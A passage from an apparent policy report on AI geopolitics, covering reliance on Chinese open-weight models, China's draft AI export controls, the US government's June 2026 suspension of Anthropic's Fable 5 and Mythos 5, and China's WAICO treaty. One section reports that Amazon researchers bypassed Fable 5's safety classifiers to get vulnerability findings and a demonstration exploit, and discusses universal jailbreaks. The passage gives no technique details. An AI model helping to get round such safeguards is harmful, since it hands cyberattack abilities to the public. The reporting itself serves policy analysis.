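The gap probably exists because the national totals cover only the most popular models, which would make those totals minimums. Other countries' models are used too little to account for it. The French company Mistral, for example, had only 0.6 percent of OpenRouter's traffic over a year.

However, OpenRouter is only a small part of the market. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), which analysed a year of OpenRouter data, notes that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Measuring use in tokens rather than spending also makes cheap models look more important. In the OpenRouter data, developers who compare prices and can switch easily now mostly choose Chinese models. These developers could also most easily stop using them, so high traffic on OpenRouter is weak evidence of dependence.

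### Rakuten AI 3.0 and SEA-LION

National projects are harder to move off Chinese models. In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from Geniac, the government's AI programme. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files then showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. These files describe a model's internal design so that software can load the weights. A specialist can often recognise a model's origin from them, but an ordinary customer would never look. The Japanese laboratory Abeja also used Geniac money to build a model on Qwen.

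Because Rakuten has the weights, DeepSeek can neither switch the model off nor see what Rakuten's customers ask. Rakuten may have inherited some of DeepSeek's censorship, depending on how it retrained the model, but otherwise it depends on DeepSeek only for newer versions. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and released its successor, V4, in late April 2026, weeks after Rakuten launched its V3-based model, the largest in Japan. To catch up, Rakuten would have to repeat its work on a newer model or pay to train one from scratch.

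Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, suggests that changing the base model is feasible. The national programme AI Singapore built earlier versions on American open-weight models from Meta and Google before it adopted China's Qwen. Texts and tests in Thai or Vietnamese remain useful with any base model, though each change requires new training and checks. Singapore relies on a Chinese supplier but has shown that it can switch suppliers. It could not switch to a non-Chinese one if the only open-weight models good enough for the purpose were Chinese.

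### The export catalogue and the rare-earth precedent

Since 2001 China's Commerce Ministry has maintained a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The catalogue covers know-how, such as production processes and designs, but generally not finished goods. In 2020 the government added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American assets. In July 2025 it added methods of extracting lithium and gallium and removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). ChinaTalk describes the recent additions as a set of dependencies that Beijing could use as weapons, mostly in the processing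 of rare earths, magnets and battery materials.

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets, and China dominates their processing. The catalogue stops Chinese companies from teaching foreigners how to process the metals, while a separate law on dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, restricts the metals themselves. In October 2025 Beijing extended the restrictions on the metals to some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). A month later, after a trade truce with Washington, it suspended the new measures for a year.

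The episode is good evidence that Beijing will use a dominant position in supply as a bargaining tool, but weaker evidence of how well this would work with AI models. A car factory has to stop when it runs out of magnets, whereas users who have already downloaded a model can keep running it after the supply is cut off.

### Announcement 48

Chinese officials were already discussing export restrictions with AI companies in July 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by RANE (2026). In a speech that month, President Xi Jinping urged developers to embrace open source and also called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure (quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026).

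On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, prohibiting the export of 14 and requiring licences for 26. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts 23 AI technologies among the 40, of which 6 would be prohibited from export and 17 would need a licence. The prohibitions include technology for generating and disguising malicious code. The technologies that would need a licence include the core technology of the largest models, some chip designs, and translation systems for China's minority languages, which its security agencies also want.

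One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. The duty applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- licenses it for use abroad
- comes under foreign ownership or control
- does anything else that the ministry later specifies

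The third case resembles that of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese regulators later had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the additions were still in draft, and thinks the ministry wants data on exports before deciding what to license.

None of the listed cases clearly covers a company that publishes its weights for everyone. DeepSeek and MiniMax apparently registered anyway to avoid the risk. An account run by China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that both had done so and had then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If the report is accurate, registration took less than a week and is not yet much of an obstacle, though a state broadcaster would be unlikely to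 publicize delays.

### Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max under the draft

The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code, design or training methods of some large models. According to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the rule would cover models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. On that reading, outsiders could not tell whether Kimi K3 was covered, because they do not know what data Moonshot used.

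The lawyers read it differently. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists important data as a separate item and joins the remaining tests with "or". Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the Chinese text, also calls them alternatives, and ChinaTalk agrees. A model therefore needs to meet only one of these:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | No | No |
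| At least 2 trillion parameters | Yes (2.8 trillion) | Yes |
| In the global top ten when exported | Yes in July, for web coding | Depends on the ranking |

Both models would be covered because of their size. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the compute threshold, partly because of how the models work. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the network handles each token. A common approximation is:

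training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The name of another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion total parameters, 95 billion of them active. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Alibaba would have needed to train it on about 175 trillion tokens, nearly five times the 36 trillion it reported for the earlier Qwen3. The parameter test covers models like this one, which the compute test would not cover.

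The top-ten test could reach much further. It mentions overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and the volume of use worldwide, and it doesn't specify whose rankings count. DeepSeek's small, cheap V4.1 Flash could qualify because it tops OpenRouter's traffic table. Companies would then need a licence for the models that foreigners use most.

The draft exempts technology that is already public. Moonshot released the full Kimi K3 model in late July, so anyone may keep copying its weights. Alibaba has usually kept its Max models closed, and it would need a licence to give a foreign company unpublished weights of Qwen3.8-Max to run. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

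### The exemption for online access

The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said in published answers that the draft controls would not apply to access through apps, websites or programming interfaces, so foreign customers could keep using Qwen3.8-Max over the internet as before. Lightweight versions on a user's own device would also be exempt. The controls would apply when a company installs a covered model on infrastructure abroad, though a Chinese company using its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. Open-source releases would also qualify for automatic licences, with approval more or less on filing.

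The exemption favours online access, the arrangement that leaves customers most dependent. If Beijing later changes its policy, a company that relies on servers in China can lose access overnight, but one that runs the model on its own servers can keep using it. Beijing may not have intended this dependence, since online access also protects trade secrets and brings in revenue.

Much depends on how freely the ministry would grant the automatic licences. Alex Colville, an analyst cited in Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), finds the licences' practical meaning unclear and thinks the rules could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud providers. Even if the ministry granted every licence, companies would have to file first, so officials would learn of each major release in advance and could tighten the procedure later.

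The comment period ended on 15 November, but Beijing did not immediately publish a final catalogue. On 1 December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still described the additions as a draft whose scope the government had yet to settle, so registration remained the only part in force. Beijing announced controls on some robots and their software on 30 November, effective 29 December, but under the separate rules for dual-use goods (UA.News, *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29*, 2026).

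### What Beijing could withhold

Nobody can take back published weights, so a Chinese order to delete DeepSeek V3 would have no practical effect in Tokyo. Closed American models give a government much more immediate power over the people who use them, as the June 2026 cut-off showed.

Beijing could withhold later models, corrections to existing ones, and technical help. Losing corrections would matter least, because anyone with the weights and enough skill can retrain a model, as Perplexity did with R1. Technical help matters more for the biggest models. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, so holding them in memory alone takes 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Few organisations can run such a system themselves, and most would rent it from a cloud company, which might want Moonshot's help setting it up.

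Beijing's leverage comes mainly from its ability to withhold new models, which would be hard to do to only one country. It can refuse to license magnets to a single Japanese company while supplying everyone else, but once a company publishes a model's weights, Japan can download them too. To cut Japan off from new models, Beijing would have to stop Chinese developers from publishing them for anyone, and those developers would lose the openness that won them foreign users.

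A two-tier system would avoid much of that harm. Chinese companies could keep publishing smaller models while officials decided, country by country, who received the largest ones. The draft would give officials the legal means to do this, since it requires licences for models of 2 trillion parameters or more, and Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion. There is no evidence that Beijing has decided to use the draft this way, and automatic licences for open releases suggest that it does not intend to.

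### How fast a frozen model loses value

The strength of this lever depends on how quickly a model becomes outdated. CAISI's scores allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek V4's deficit of 460 points against GPT-5.5 represents about eight months of progress, so the frontier moved by about 57.5 points a month. With 400 points to each tenfold change in the odds, a model frozen for t months compares with an up-to-date successor as follows:

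frozen model's odds = successor's odds ÷ 10^(57.5 × t / 400)

If the successor solves a task 90 percent of the time, the frozen model's results would be:

| Months frozen | Points behind | Frozen model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 173 | 77% |
| 6 | 345 | 55% |
| 12 | 690 | 14% |

This assumes that Chinese models would otherwise have improved at the same steady pace as American ones, and it depends on CAISI's choice of tests. It also applies to hard tasks. On an easy task that the successor gets right 9,999 times out of 10,000, a model left unchanged for a year would still succeed 99.5 percent of the time. A bank that uses Qwen to sort letters could keep the same version for years.

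A reasonable estimate is that a frozen model loses most of its advantage within six to twelve months for difficult programming or research, but only slowly for routine work. Customers' behaviour fits this estimate. In late February 2026 the most popular models on OpenRouter included MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, according to ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* (2026). By early October none of them was in the top five. None of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face was released in 2026, which suggests that small models last much longer once developers have built them into software.

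Even this overstates the loss from a Chinese embargo, because customers could switch from the frozen model to the best alternative. They would lose only the difference between that alternative and the Chinese model they couldn't get. The supply of non-Chinese open-weight models therefore largely determines how much pressure Beijing could apply.

### American measures against Chinese models

Washington has also considered banning or restricting Chinese models, but existing U.S. measures mostly address other problems. During 2025 many federal agencies and states barred DeepSeek's app from government devices. This keeps officials' data off Chinese servers but doesn't affect companies that run the weights on servers in the United States. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to the company but doesn't stop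 them from using its models, which are available through Amazon's cloud.

Officials and commentators can also apply pressure without a ban, as the Commerce Department did by publicising CAISI's tests of DeepSeek. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) names Airbnb and Coinbase as users of Chinese models and argues that these models undermine American investment of about $700 billion a year, partly through theft, by which it means distillation. If the charge is right, a customer who chooses a cheap Chinese model helps reward the copying of an American one. But a ban would hurt customers as well as the alleged thieves, because start-ups such as Lindy would pay more than their foreign competitors. It would also be hard to enforce, because the government would have trouble finding a model inside a company's private software.

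Hsu (2026), writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, calls a ban a mistake even though he thinks China's generosity was always temporary. US sanctions that kept cloud companies from hosting the next Qwen would affect a Japanese or Indian developer much as if Beijing had refused to export it. The United States would be using the dependence on Chinese models that it warns about, and would be blamed for doing so.

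### Testing and Western open-weight models

Testing lets buyers learn about censorship and security flaws while keeping the low prices. But keeping tests current is hard, because about 200 new Qwen derivatives appear every day and popular models change within months. Governments could at least require projects that take public money to disclose which model they started from. That would cost almost nothing, and Japanese taxpayers would have learned which model Rakuten used without someone having to inspect its files. Neither tests nor disclosure would give Rakuten a replacement if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models.

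Hsu proposes that the United States and its allies build and deploy their own open-weight models on a large scale. Nvidia began organising such work in March 2026, when it formed the Nemotron Coalition, in which Mistral, Perplexity, the Indian company Sarvam and others pool data and compute to develop open frontier models. Nvidia profits when more people run models on their own chips, so its commercial interest in open models will probably last.

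Other companies have less reason to join. A developer that spends billions of dollars on a frontier model needs to earn the money back, but publishing the weights lets every cloud company sell access to the model. Chinese laboratories could also download it instead of having to distil it through thousands of questions, and nobody could withdraw it if it proved useful for cyberattacks. A cheaper aim would be to publish models good enough that losing access to Chinese ones would be only an inconvenience. These models would need to stay close to the best Chinese open-weight models but not match the frontier, and even that might require public money.

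### Open weights and dissidents

Restrictions on open weights could also harm people living under repressive governments. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, makes this case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). An activist who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends the plan to a company. Governments can demand it, and spies or rogue employees can steal it. With a downloaded model, the plan can stay on the activist's laptop. Paying for a closed model also usually requires a bank card, which billions of people can't get. Gladstein reports that activists have used AI to build apps for prisoners' families and tools for communicating when the internet is down.

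Gladstein goes too far in calling open weights the only safe option. Iran's police can seize a laptop in Tehran much more easily than they can obtain records from a company in California. Gladstein's argument is stronger in countries such as India, where American companies have offices and customers to protect and are more likely to comply with a government's request. Gladstein also concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone can't run the assistants activists need. Models that can tend to need expensive hardware or a rented server, and renting brings back some of the privacy problem.

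Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which is a particular problem for Chinese, Uyghur and Tibetan activists. Running Kimi on a private computer hides their questions from the police, but the model may still refuse to help organise a petition in Dalian. It would be less likely to refuse similar help to an activist from Venezuela.

Police can download the same weights, as forces in China have done with DeepSeek's. But the Chinese government would have capable models even if nobody published any, because it can call on the companies that make them, and dissidents can't. Closing the weights would hurt Beijing's opponents more than Beijing, though it might hinder a poorer autocracy that has no AI companies. Announcement 48 would have little effect on most laptop users, since small models usually fall below its thresholds and it exempts lightweight versions on personal devices. It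 would matter more to groups that rent servers to run the largest Chinese models.

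## The June 2026 cut-off of American frontier models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, both of them closed. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the order as the first export control to target specific AI models. The order made no exception for allies and stayed in force for 18 days.

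### From release to recall

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, so Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous cyber work. A jailbreak of Fable 5 might therefore give anyone some of Mythos 5's abilities.

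Researchers at Amazon bypassed part of these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The government heard about their report. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

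Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of these companies and institutions. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again before any organisation in France. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

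### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Commerce's letter had cited national security without giving details, and six days later the government had still not publicly explained the decision (Duncan, 2026). The fullest official account came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, Commerce's export control agency, told Congress that the restrictions addressed national security concerns and were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026). He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

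Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government used this power without a transparent legal process or a clear technical basis. The company also argued that the bypass exposed no unusual capability. When it tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found them. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. If these tests are right, the order denied British users an ability they could get from a Chinese model.

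But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only the bypass that Amazon found. Officials may have been more worried about future bypasses. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually discover a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities, and only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from accessing Mythos 5.

That is a reasonable concern, but an export control doesn't address it well. Fable 5 returned after Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. A universal jailbreak was presumably almost as likely on 1 July as on 12 June. Export controls are also aimed at foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the same technique.

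### An unpublished letter and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. In April 2025 it used one to halt exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors, according to National Law Review.

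Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

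These grounds probably do not support everything Commerce did. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the foreigner does not receive the technology or source code behind it. It had also never used a provision about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner.

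In defence of the government's position, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and argues that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. It is unsettled whether someone who only reads a model's answers has received any technology. Tech Policy Press describes a grey zone in which neither companies nor governments know who is responsible.

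The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had taken a very different approach. It sorted countries into tiers and required licences for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies could expect to be refused a licence to send those weights outside a short list of allies. The rule did not cover open-weight models. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that Nvidia and a large trade association immediately attacked the rule as harmful to American competitiveness.

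| | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Published regulation with 120 days for comments | Unpublished letter to one company |
| Subject | Advanced chips and closed-model weights | Any use of two models |
| Treatment of foreigners | Varied by country | The same for all |
| Time to comply | Four months for most provisions | 90 minutes |
| Outcome | Commerce never enforced it | Commerce lifted it after 18 days |

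The Diffusion Rule treated even allies unequally. It left Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO and the EU, off its list of close allies. But it would not have stopped a Polish company from using Claude over the internet, because the weights would have stayed on servers in the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation. A year later it imposed much harsher restrictions on two models.

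Morrison Foerster explains that the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the control on model weights. The same document set new limits on remote access to chips. The 2018 law is still in force, so Commerce could try to send another letter like the one in June.

### Who can use Mythos now

Before the order, Anthropic had been giving more foreign defenders access to its models. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to about 50 partners, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that British banks would soon get it too. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. Capital Brief, citing the *Financial Times*, lists Britain, Australia, France, Germany, India and Japan among the countries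 gaining access, along with NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Ten days later the order shut all of them out of Mythos 5. Some may have kept access to Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Access remained unequal after the controls ended, because Mythos 5 was at first restored only to approved American organisations. In September, tbreak (2026) reported that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to a set of American organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the US government.

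Foreigners' chances had improved by October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now offers Mythos at three levels to applicants who can prove who they are and what work they do:

| Tier | Permitted work | Applicants | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | About two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks or more |
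| Specialized | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | No set time; with the US government |

The main conditions concern identity, security precautions and the type of work, and do not mention nationality. Anthropic accepts CHECK, a British government accreditation, as evidence that a testing company is genuine, so it evidently expects applications from Britain. Foreign companies may also benefit without using the model directly. Since August, Anthropic has run Mythos 5 inside a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

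The US government still has a say in the highest tier of access, Specialized Access. If SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks, wanted to use this tier to attack its own systems and find their weaknesses, it would have to describe its planned tests, and American officials would help decide whether it could run them. Separately, on 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to the security teams of American public bodies through a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix*, 2026).

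### What a delay costs defenders

Participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed vulnerabilities between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). At the consultancy Booz Allen, one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. These figures probably overstate the gain in security. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the participants repaired. People still have to check the reported flaws, and Anthropic expects this to become the bottleneck.

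Foreigners get some of this benefit even if they can't use the model. When an American company repairs a flaw in a widely used browser or operating system, the update also protects a hospital in Lyon. But the hospital gets no such help with software that only it or its French suppliers use. Unequal access therefore mostly harms the security of private and local code, which includes many of the systems that run power stations and public services.

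Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. A foreign organisation that lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June and could first apply for its successor in early October waited nearly four months. If Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months, the wait took up between half and nearly all of the head start. The loss may have been smaller. In July the British and American testing institutes found Kimi K3 well below the frontier in cyber tasks, so the head start in this field may be longer. Organisations that still had Mythos Preview could also use it for defence.

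### Building European models or securing access

At the G7 summit that month, with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI present, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Macron argued that this would hurt the American AI companies as well as the economies building on their models, National Law Review reports. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

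The order shut out British users even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. British banks received no advance notice.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects the views of several researchers, who all saw the order as a warning but disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European governments built up together to compete with American companies. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build models that compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and would instead secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade.

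The evidence on capability favours Röttger. National Law Review reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Stanford's AI Index counted 59 notable model releases from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones, and no other country had more than eight. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that Mistral, the leading French developer, has fallen far behind in the past two years, and that Germany lacks the large data centres and electricity a rival would need.

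Even a French bank with a perfect contract would have lost Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic could not lawfully have honoured it. Only a promise from the US government would have helped, and only if the US stood to lose a lot by breaking it. The plan therefore depends on Röttger's trade threats, and the EU would have to be willing to carry them out against the country that guarantees much of its defence.

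A more modest aim would be to keep an acceptable substitute ready. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy argues that digital sovereignty means being able to use critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, which does not require self-sufficiency. Downloaded model weights largely provide that ability, whoever made them. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against relying on companies to keep publishing their weights, so he wants Europe to have several providers of its own.

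Many "sovereign" models already depend on foreign ones. More than a third of the national projects that start from an open model use an American one, according to National Law Review, and the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen. South Korea has been stricter, and reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme for using components that others had trained. But such strictness lowers performance, and nearly all national projects still run on Nvidia's chips.

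The EU, Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea are putting public money into sovereign AI, but these efforts were under way before the June cut-off, so they are poor evidence of a reaction to it. The EU, for example, announced its "gigafactories", large AI data centres, in February 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated in October, notes reports that the shutdown renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology, but it identifies no new programme or agreement.

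The most specific commitments that followed were those Anthropic made to the US government: earlier access to its most capable models before release, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic did not promise foreign customers notice of a future cut-off. The commitments it did make may reduce the chance of another sudden order, since officials will know more about a model before it goes on sale, but they also bring the company closer to the government whose orders its foreign customers fear.

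### Bargaining power, trust and Chinese models

The US government can now influence who gets the best models without issuing an order. On 26 June, the day of the trusted-partner exemption, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who those partners were. National Law Review identifies the developer as OpenAI and reports that it agreed to let the government approve or reject certain customers. If access to new models depends on official goodwill, an ally risks losing that access in any dispute with Washington, even if American officials never raise the possibility.

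Some American politicians want to treat allies better. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* quotes Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, as saying that the United States should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Her proposal would help Australia, but giving some allies "priority access" makes others wait longer, and France, Germany and Japan are not in the Five Eyes.

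Australia may also have bargaining power, because Anthropic is considering it as a location for data centres to train its models. This resembles Röttger's plan. The data centres would give Canberra a way to make a cut-off expensive, but they would not by themselves protect Australian users, because the June order applied to foreigners wherever they were.

The episode also weakens Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support a democratic coalition. After June, a government considering that offer has to ask how long the benefits would last. It may still accept, since China's terms could be worse, but it has more reason to keep a second supplier.

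Chinese developers were well placed to be that supplier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and a company that had just lost access to Fable 5 had an obvious reason to want a cheap model it could run itself.

There is little sign so far that the order led many customers to switch to Chinese models. Chinese models had about 61 percent of OpenRouter traffic in mid-2026, according to National Law Review, compared with 53 percent in late November. These figures may not cover the same models, but they don't suggest a lasting surge. Price probably matters more to most developers on OpenRouter than fear of a cut-off. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days when the order came, so hardly anyone depended on it, and Anthropic's older models still worked. An order against a model that companies had used for two years would be a much harsher test. Geiping worries about such a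 case because AI is becoming part of everyday economic activity.

### Cut-offs by liberal and autocratic suppliers

The American order seems to have had a better motive than typical economic coercion. Commerce had a plausible security concern and didn't publicly ask foreign governments for anything in return for lifting the order, whereas Beijing used its rare-earth controls of October 2025 as a bargaining tool in a trade dispute. But outsiders can't be sure of the motive, because Commerce never published the letter. Just Security notes speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of the company's separate quarrel with the Pentagon.

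American law offered more ways to object. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A bipartisan group of House members questioned the order's legal basis in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and Kessler had to answer for it at a public hearing. A Chinese company or its foreign customers could hardly expect as much from courts and a legislature that the Communist Party controls.

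These remedies did not bring Fable 5 back, however. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended before any court had ruled on them. In the Pentagon dispute, a judge blocked part of the government's action within a month, which is quick for a court but would have been too slow to shorten an 18-day shutdown. American courts can therefore protect a foreign business against a long cut-off rather than a sudden one.

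China gave more notice than the United States did. Beijing published its draft controls on AI exports and accepted comments for a month, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice. Neither country is clearly quicker to reverse its restrictions. China suspended its new rare-earth measures about a month after announcing them, and the United States reversed its H20 order in July 2025, after about three months.

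The reversals had different causes. China relented after a truce that Washington, the affected customers' government, had helped negotiate. In June, Macron could complain to Trump in person, but Anthropic says it worked out the terms for restoring Europeans' access to Fable 5 with American officials and partners such as Amazon.

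## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the contest over rules

Most countries have no frontier AI developer and have had little part in writing rules for AI, and China is now offering them a part. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters there. The treaty gives WAICO little power over its members, so its influence will depend mostly on the standards, training and diplomatic wording it helps to spread.

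### From the 2025 proposal to the signing

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping issued in October 2023. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Li also presented a thirteen-point action plan, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a road map for developing and governing AI internationally. Xi promoted the proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. But before the signing ceremony, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

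Xi opened the 2026 conference the next day with offers to developing countries. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, set up cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and help 30 countries use Mazu, its AI system for severe-weather warnings. Homeland Security News Wire also sees WAICO as a way to spread Chinese open-weight models abroad.

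The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year. If China spread them evenly over about 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight. That could still matter to a ministry with only a handful of people who understand AI.

### What the treaty provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law, goes through the treaty article by article. WAICO's four purposes are to develop human-centred AI available to all, expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI, and address AI's risks together. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, coordinating members' rules and technical standards, and supporting open-source development. It may work only on civilian AI, which rules out weapons but presumably not police cameras.

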